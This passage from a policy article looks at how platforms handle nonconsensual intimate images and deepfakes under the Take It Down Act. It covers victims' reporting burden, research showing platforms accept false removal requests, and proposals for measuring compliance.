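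Ten participants said how long it took before they could stop dealing with reports. Three needed 12 hours or less, and seven needed months or years. Two others were still reporting pictures when the researchers interviewed them. The researchers recruited partly through a victims' organization, so these cases may be worse than average. However, they interviewed only people who had started a report, which leaves out those who gave up earlier. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association says many victims don't know how to report images or preserve evidence.

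The 48-hour rule should shorten the wait after each report, but it doesn't reduce the number of reports a victim has to file. If the Logan student's picture reached 20 websites and she needed 20 minutes to find, record and report each copy, the first round of reports would take almost seven hours. She would then have to check whether each site had complied and keep looking for new copies. AI adds to the work because, as Techdirt points out, an abuser can quickly make many different pictures of the same person, which hash matching won't link to one another.

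Better reporting forms would help. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. The companies used different terms for intimate images and placed them in different categories, so a victim who had learned one system had to start again on the next. Most platforms also did not immediately hide a reported picture. Harlan and colleagues criticize systems that hide a picture only from the person who reported it, who may think it is gone while everyone else can still see it.

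They recommend standard categories across platforms and clearer messages about what happens after a report. One of them, Crockett, advises StopNCII and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, so the recommendations come from people close to groups that help victims. These changes would cost less than most of the other measures, and neither Utah's law nor the federal act prevents companies from making them.

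### False and abusive requests

Free-speech groups worry that people will use fast removal against lawful pictures. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative also considers the Take It Down Act "highly susceptible to abuse".

The experiment on X supports that concern. X removed 25 AI-generated pictures after Li and colleagues claimed copyright in them on behalf of five invented women with randomly generated addresses, though probably nobody owned the copyright. X also suspended the accounts that had posted the pictures. In a trial run, X asked for more information after the researchers sent a very short notice, which suggests that it checked whether notices were complete but not whether they were true. The Take It Down Act should be at least as easy to abuse, because it has neither copyright law's counter-notices nor its liability for knowingly false claims.

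The experiment shows that false requests can work, but it didn't measure how often people send them. Platforms may check so little because they receive so many copyright notices. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that Google was receiving about 30 million removal requests a week in January 2024. If only 1 percent were wrong, that would be 300,000 mistakes a week. But large media companies use automated systems to send copyright notices, while a Take It Down request has to come from the person depicted or someone acting for them. Platforms should therefore receive far fewer Take It Down requests and have more time to review each one.

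Some feared abuses are also easier to stop than others. Techdirt notes that President Trump said he would use the act against unflattering speech about himself. The act covers only intimate pictures, so a moderator can easily reject a report of a critical article or an ordinary photograph. A false report about an adult performer is much harder to detect, because consensual and nonconsensual nudes can look the same.

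Supporters of fast removal can reply that a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall a deepfake that thousands of people have copied. That is a good reason to remove first and investigate afterward. The investigation still matters because a performer can lose income while her work is offline, and more if the platform suspends her account.

Stricter identity checks would stop some false reports, but they would also make victims give more personal information to companies they may not trust. An appeal process and a penalty for knowingly false requests would be better, because neither would delay the first removal and the penalty would not apply to victims who made honest mistakes.

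### Measuring the rule since May 2026

The experiment on X, the forum study and the interviews took place before the federal duty began, so they can't show whether the duty has made removal faster. The May check in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* covered only reporting forms, and a company can provide a good form and still ignore the reports it receives.

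The act doesn't require platforms to publish what they do with requests. On the day the duty began, Techdirt asked platforms to include in their regular transparency reports how many requests they received and rejected, how long removal took on average, and how many pictures they later restored. It suggested the end of 2026 as a reasonable time to start.

The number of restored pictures may be the most useful of these measures, because the others are easy to misread. A platform could report a short average removal time because it removes everything without looking. A high rejection rate could mean that many people send false requests or that the platform turns away real victims. Complaints to the FTC can rise because platforms ignore more requests or because more people learn that they can complain.

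Repeating the experiment on X with Take It Down requests would show more clearly how quickly platforms remove images, because the researchers would know exactly what they had sent and when. They would also need to test small websites, where copyright notices worked worst. Such a test would raise an ethical problem that Li and colleagues faced in 2024, because the researchers would have to post sexual images and send false requests.
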